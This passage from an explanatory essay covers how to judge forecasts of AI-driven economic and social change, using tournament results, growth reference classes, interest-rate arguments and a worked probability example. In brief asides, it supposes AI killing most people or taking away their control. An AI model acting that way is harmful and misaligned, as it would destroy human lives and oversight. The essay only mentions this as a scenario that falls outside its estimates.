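Forecasters did well on things that change steadily, such as population, which official projections already predicted accurately. In the largest miss, the top forecasters underestimated the biggest AI training run about 17-fold, though ChatGPT was already out when Metaculus published the results in February 2023. But they overestimated the speed of the fastest publicly ranked supercomputer, so they weren't simply too cautious about computing.

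The democracy forecasts missed largely because V-Dem, the research institute behind the figures, no longer classifies the United States as a liberal democracy. Adding back its roughly 340 million people would raise the total to over 0.9 billion, close to both forecasts. Small changes in a country's score can therefore produce a very large error in this kind of forecast.

Deaths from terrorism are even harder to score. Forecasters expected 19,000 to 20,000 in 2025, and the Global Terrorism Index reports 5,582. The gap may not be a serious mistake by the forecasters, because the index now uses a different database from the one behind the original series, which had counted over 20,000 deaths a year shortly before the tournament. The forecasts for 2052 and 2122 will also be hard to score if the organisations that publish these statistics change their methods or stop collecting them.

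## How should a prediction of radical change be judged?

People who have forecast AI about equally well so far still disagree widely about 2050, so readers cannot settle the question by following whoever has the best record. Readers can instead check how often changes as large as the predicted one have happened, ask what the forecaster's method can show, and put a probability on each claim the prediction depends on. They should also decide beforehand which events would change their minds.

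### Two sets of past cases

Arguments about AI and growth rarely change anyone's mind. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) cites the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where participants estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100. The median superforecaster said 5% and the median AI expert said 25%. After they had read each other's reasoning, the superforecasters' median fell to 2.5% and the experts' stayed the same. In a follow-up, 22 people spent 20 to 80 hours each on the other side's arguments and still did not converge. The essay's author, who doubts that growth will explode, concludes that the arguments are weak, so people rely on the beliefs they started with.

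Those beliefs depend largely on the reference class, the set of past cases from which someone takes a base rate. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, describes two reference classes. One is income per person in the richest countries, which has grown at a steady rate for 150 years. The other is world output, whose growth has sped up greatly over 10,000 years. *Hyperbolic growth* lists how many years each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0: 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15, 20 and over 20. The list supports the view that growth accelerated until 1975 and has been steady or slowing since.

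The steady period contains only six generations of 25 years, none of which brought a new era of growth. If each generation had a 10% chance of bringing one, six in a row would still pass without one 53% of the time.

The longer record contains two great transitions, to farming and to industry, and the chance of a third within 25 years depends on how one counts:

- **By years.** Two transitions in about 10,000 years is one every 5,000, or a 0.5% chance in 25 years.
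- **By doublings.** Hanson found that each era multiplied world output by a few hundred, which takes about eight doublings. The world has had roughly 24 doublings and two transitions. At one transition per 12 doublings, and one doubling every 25 years, the chance is about 8%.
- **By a regular pattern.** If every era ends after about eight doublings, the industrial era is nearly over, since output has doubled about seven times since 1765. Someone who believed this might give a 50% chance.

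A reader commenting on *Phase transitions and AGI* points out that even if the pattern is real, little is known about the time between transitions. Two cases are too few to show which way of counting is right.

A reader can use both reference classes by taking a weighted average of the probabilities they imply. The table uses illustrative weights and, for the steady record, an illustrative 2% chance of a new era within 25 years.

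| Weight on the steady record | Long record counted by doublings (8%) | Long record as a regular pattern (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 7% |
| 75% | 4% | 14% |
| 50% | 5% | 26% |
| 25% | 7% | 38% |

The weights matter a lot in the last column but very little in the middle one. Two people who both give the long record half the weight can still differ by a factor of five if they count its cases differently.

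One theory may explain both the long record of accelerating growth and the recent record of steady growth, which gives a basis for deciding how much weight each should get. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy dates the end of the old feedback loop between output, population and ideas to about 1880, which would explain why growth stopped speeding up soon afterwards. Advanced AI could restore the loop, so the long record is a better guide to futures with advanced AI, and the recent record to futures without it. The weights then depend largely on whether advanced AI will arrive, which people can study directly. Even if it does arrive, the recent record should keep some weight, because tasks that only people can do might still hold growth back.

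### What each method can show

| Method | Good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Extending a trend | Quantities with long, steady records | Cannot show when the trend will end |
| Economic models | Finding which assumptions matter most | Cannot supply the assumptions |
| Detailed scenarios | Finding steps that a general claim leaves out | Persuade people more than they should |
| Expert surveys | Showing how widely informed people disagree | Sensitive to wording, and experts share blind spots |
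| Markets and bets | Rewarding people for being right | Prices reflect many things at once, and distant bets pay little |

Two methods can give very different answers to the same question. *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, a discussion of Davidson's report, quotes him comparing two Open Philanthropy estimates of the chance of human-level AI by 2100. Ajeya Cotra extended trends in computing power, estimated when it would match the brain's, and arrived at 80%. Davidson compared AI with earlier technologies and arrived at about 20%. Neither method is obviously wrong, so a reader who has seen only one of the estimates should be less confident in it than its author.

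Economic models have a similar problem. Jones and Tonetti's model produces either ordinary or explosive growth, depending on how fast machines improve. The model is still useful because it shows why evidence about the speed of automation matters. A critic who accepts the model but rejects a forecast based on it has to dispute the assumed rate of improvement.

A survey can produce inconsistent predictions. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do human work better and more cheaply. Those asked about every *task* gave a median date of 2047, and those asked about every *occupation* gave 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. A single date from a survey is therefore hard to judge without knowing exactly what the question was.

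### Why more detail makes a scenario less likely

A scenario with more details is easier to imagine, but every detail is another way for it to be wrong. If a scenario makes ten independent claims, each 80% likely, the chance that all ten are true is about 11%.

People often judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than one of its parts. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would break off relations. The second group's estimate was about three times as high, although its scenario included the first group's event. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the story more convincing.

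*AI 2040*, the sequel to *AI 2027*, is a recent, very detailed scenario. In its preferred future, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* reports that the American economy still grows 50% in 2032 and an average of 100% a year through 2037, while employment falls to 12%. The newsletter finds these numbers absurd and suggests that one absurd premise may discredit a whole scenario. That is a good reason to reject the scenario as a forecast, since five years of 100% growth would make the economy 32 times as large. It is a weaker reason to reject the broader claim that AI could make growth much faster, because that claim does not depend on a treaty or a particular year.

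Multiplying the probabilities of a long list of steps can also give an answer that is too low. Ten steps at 70% each have a joint chance of under 3% if they are independent. But if the first five steps succeed, AI is probably going well, so the later steps become more likely. There may also be other routes to the same result. It is therefore better to estimate each step's probability assuming the earlier ones have happened, and then add up the probabilities of all the routes.

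### The test from interest rates

Investors lose money when they are wrong, so their expectations are worth checking. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that interest rates should rise well before explosive growth begins. People who expect to be ten times richer in 20 years have little reason to save now and may want to borrow. Less saving and more borrowing raise the real interest rate (the rate after inflation). People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save, so that expectation should raise rates too.

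The simplest version of the theory is:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption. ρ combines people's impatience with the yearly risk of extinction, and σ measures how willing they are to move spending from one year to another. Chow and colleagues set ρ at 1% and σ at 1. Growth of 1% then gives an interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

Their data suggest a weaker link. When forecasters in up to 89 countries expected growth to be one percentage point higher, real interest rates rose by an average of about half a point. At that ratio, 30% growth would mean a real rate of about 17%, which would still be extraordinary. Changes in expected growth explained at most 10% of the changes in rates, so most movements in rates have other causes.

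Real rates are high by recent standards but far below these levels. *US-Anleihen* (2026) gives a real yield of 3.19% on 30-year US government bonds in late November. EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026) reports that the ten-year yield was 2.91% on 2 December. That is about one percentage point higher than a year earlier but well below the record of 4.41% from January 2000.

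Analysts disagree about how much of the rise AI explains:

- Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reports that investors mainly blame heavy borrowing by governments and AI companies. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar firms had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, double the total for all of 2025.
- Morningstar's *What's Actually Driving Bond Yields Higher* (2026) attributes the rise to a strong economy, helped by spending on AI. It expects the boost to fade by 2029.
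- The bank ING, according to Financial Express' *AI boom blamed for 20% of US bond yield surge*, credits AI with about a fifth of the rise in long-term yields, and attributes about 70% of that fifth to hopes of faster growth.

On ING's figures, hopes of AI-driven growth account for about 14% of the rise. If that share applies to the one-point rise in the ten-year real yield, it accounts for 0.14 points. The half-point ratio above would then imply that investors raised their growth forecasts by about 0.3 points a year, far short of explosive growth. Morningstar reports that two-year yields rose more than twice as much as 30-year yields in 2026. If investors had begun to expect explosive growth in the 2040s, long-term yields should have risen more.

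### What interest rates cannot show

Even a substantial chance of explosive growth would barely move interest rates. A bond that pays out in 30 years is worth buying only for the futures in which the buyer will still need the money. Suppose there is a probability p that, before then, AI either makes everyone so rich that extra money hardly matters or kills everyone. In the model of Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, this raises the yearly interest rate by about:

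−ln(1 − p) ÷ 30

If p is 50%, the rate rises by 2.3 points, but if p is 10%, it rises by only 0.35 points, which is easy to miss among the effects of deficits, central bank decisions and oil prices. Today's rates are therefore good evidence that investors are not confident of explosive growth, but they are compatible with a 10% chance of it.

Andrews and Farboodi also show that bond prices cannot distinguish between the two extremes, which they call "bliss" and "doom". They found that yields fell by an average of more than 0.12 points around 15 releases of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. In their model, this means the releases made investors expect slower growth or made both extremes seem less likely. Fifteen events is a small sample, and other news arrived at the same time. Yields fell again during an AI scare in October 2026, as Yardeni (2026) describes in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears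 and Lowers Bond Yields*. The simple theory predicts that fear of extinction raises yields, but investors who fear a weaker economy often buy safe bonds, which lowers yields.

Chow and colleagues accept several exceptions to their theory. If AI might make some people rich and others poor, people may save more in case they are among the losers, which would keep interest rates low. Rates would also stay low if people cared mainly about being richer than their neighbours, or if new products kept money as useful as before. Someone who expects a treatment for ageing in 2045, for example, has a good reason to save for it. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects more generally that the effect of economic growth on saving depends on what kind of growth people expect.

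Investors may also be wrong. In an earlier post, Chow and colleagues wrote that low long-term interest rates meant either that transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or that markets were badly underestimating it. An investor who thinks markets are underestimating it has to wait years for them to agree, which may explain why few try to correct the error.

Share prices are even harder to interpret. Chow and colleagues point out that faster growth raises both future profits and the interest rate at which investors discount them, so share prices could rise or fall. Governments might also take over the most successful AI company, or the profits from AI might go to a firm that has not sold shares to the public.

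The economist Tyler Cowen wants people who predict an AI catastrophe to back their views with trades. Hindustan Times' *You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse* explains that this is difficult because insurers avoid AI risks, which they have too little evidence to price, and nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out. One solution is to pay the pessimist first. In 2017, Bryan Caplan gave the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity still exists in 2030. This is in effect a loan at about 5.5% a year, so it has the same weakness as the bond market, which is that someone who thought extinction quite unlikely might accept it because they needed the money.

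### Can anyone predict the distant future at all?

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, even in principle. The growth of knowledge strongly influences history, he reasoned, and nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will discover later, because anyone who could state a future discovery today would already have made it.

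The argument is a serious problem for detailed accounts of life in 2050. A forecaster in 1900 could not have described antibiotics or the internet, nor therefore the lives that depended on them. Advanced AI would make this problem worse by speeding up discovery. In general, forecasters who predict more radical change can know less about what comes after it.

But people can often predict that someone will solve a problem without knowing the solution. The experts who estimated how soon AI would help solve a Millennium Prize problem did not need to have a proof. Their forecast was too cautious, but people could check it.

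Predictions of radical change can still be checked against broad limits. New knowledge is unlikely to let signals travel faster than light, and it cannot change the arithmetic of compound growth. Anyone who predicts decades of explosive growth therefore has to explain where the energy and materials would come from.

Popper himself exempted conditional claims. He thought economists could still test theories by predicting what would happen under stated conditions. For example, economists can predict that if employers can copy workers cheaply and legally, wages will fall towards the cost of a copy, without knowing how the copying will work or when it will become possible. Readers can therefore put more trust in a claim that life will change greatly than in any particular picture of the result.

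### A worked example

Suppose a reader wants the probability that daily life will be radically different by 2051, meaning that a typical person in a large country passes at least four of the seven thresholds on the checklist. All the numbers below are illustrative:

- Advanced AI arrives by 2040: 50%.
- If it does, economic growth then exceeds 10% a year: 20%.
- With advanced AI and growth above 10%, daily life passes the threshold: 80%.
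- With advanced AI but slower growth, daily life passes the threshold: 30%.
- Without advanced AI by 2040, daily life passes the threshold anyway: 4%.

The most familiar route requires all of the first three claims to be true, and its probability is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 8%. Advanced AI with slower growth adds 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3, or 12%. This route includes changes that don't require rapid growth, such as less housework and shorter working hours, as well as growth of 6% to 10% a year, which would still meet the income threshold. The last route covers AI that arrives in the 2040s and breakthroughs that don't need advanced AI, and adds 0.5 × 0.04, or 2%. The total is 22%, most of which comes from the second and third routes.

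The next table changes one number at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Number changed | Low value | Total | High value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI by 2040 | 25% | 13% | 75% | 31% |
| Growth above 10%, given advanced AI | 5% | 18% | 50% | 30% |
| Radical change, given AI and fast growth | 50% | 19% | 95% | 24% |
| Radical change, given AI and slower growth | 10% | 14% | 60% | 34% |
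| Radical change without advanced AI by 2040 | 1% | 21% | 10% | 25% |
| All five | | 4% | | 61% |

In this example, the chance of radical change *without* fast growth matters most. Varying it across its range moves the total by 20 points. Varying the chance of growth above 10%, which economists and AI researchers argue about far more, moves the total by 12. This ranking depends on the ranges, so it would be different for a reader who was already sure about one of the numbers. The final row shows why the central figure should not be reported alone. Someone who chose every low value and someone who chose every high value would be 57 points apart, without either making an obvious mistake.

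The example leaves out catastrophe. The checklist describes the life of a typical living person, so the chance that AI kills most people or takes away their control needs a separate estimate.

### How to state a prediction so that others can score it

Muehlhauser's review for Open Philanthropy includes old forecasts of very different quality. One was a 1972 forecast that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000. The actual figure was about 370, so we can see that the forecast was about 10 parts per million too high. Another was a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and no measurement could show whether that came true.

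A prediction of radical change needs more than a numerical threshold. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives Ege Erdil's earlier median date for US growth above 5% a year as 2055 to 2060. This is much easier to check than a forecast of "transformative AI", but the US economy already grew about 6% in 2021 as it recovered from the pandemic recession. A forecast of fast growth should therefore exclude such rebounds.

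"AI will transform ordinary people's lives by mid-century" could become: "In 2050, US median household income, after inflation, will be at least four times its 2025 level, according to the Census Bureau. Probability: 8%." To make such a forecast useful, its author should also:

1. Name a backup source or a judge.
2. Give a simple forecast for comparison. Growth of 2% a year would multiply income by only 1.6.
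3. State any condition just as precisely. "If advanced AI arrives" needs a test and a date of its own.
4. Add related forecasts for earlier years.

Forecasts for earlier dates matter because a single result is weak evidence of whether a low probability was accurate. If median income fails to quadruple, a forecaster who said 8% and one who said 1% will both look right. Twenty forecasts from each for 2028 and 2031, on wages, working hours and robot sales, would show much sooner which of them understood what was happening.

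### What to watch until 2031

In a talk summarised in almamater.at's *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future*, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI asked what evidence would change economists' minds. The table proposes some observations and links each to a number in the worked example. The thresholds are suggestions.

| What to watch | Should raise the estimate | Should lower it | Number affected |
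|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | Progress keeps speeding up even when computing power grows slowly | Progress slows as spending slows | Advanced AI by 2040 |
| Jobs done on computers | AI completes projects lasting months without human checks | People still decide and check most of the work | Advanced AI by 2040 |
| Household robots | Over a million sold a year, working without remote operators | Still need remote operators for common chores | Advanced AI by 2040, and change with slower growth |
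| US output per hour | Grows 4% a year or more for three years, without a recession beforehand | Stays below 2.5% a year | Growth above 10% |
| Working hours in which people use AI (5.3% in August 2026) | Above 25% | Below 10% | Growth above 10% |
| AI-designed drugs | Win approval at least twice as often as other drugs | Fail as often as other drugs | Change with slower growth |
| Americans aged 25 to 54 with a job (about 80%) | Below 75% while the economy grows | Stays near 80% | Change with slower growth |

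Ordinary forecasts provide a baseline. Morningstar expects the US economy to grow 1.7% in 2028, and the consensus among forecasters is 2.1%. A good business cycle could explain even 3% growth that year. AI test scores would be less informative than most of the rows above, because AI could keep setting records without changing how most people live.

An observation should change an estimate only as far as it is more likely in one future than in the other. Suppose the reader with the 22% estimate thinks that output per hour has a 30% chance of passing the 4% mark by 2031 if radical change is coming, and a 5% chance if it is not. If productivity does pass the mark, the estimate should rise to:

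(0.22 × 0.30) ÷ (0.22 × 0.30 + 0.78 × 0.05) = 63%

If it does not, the estimate should fall only to 17%, because slow productivity growth until 2031 is likely in either case. Five years of slow growth would therefore be weak evidence against radical change by 2051, while three years of record growth would be strong evidence for it. The rows also overlap, since capable robots would raise productivity too, so readers should not treat any two of these signs as fully independent. Writing down the 30% and the 5% now makes it harder to decide in 2031 that one had expected whatever happened.
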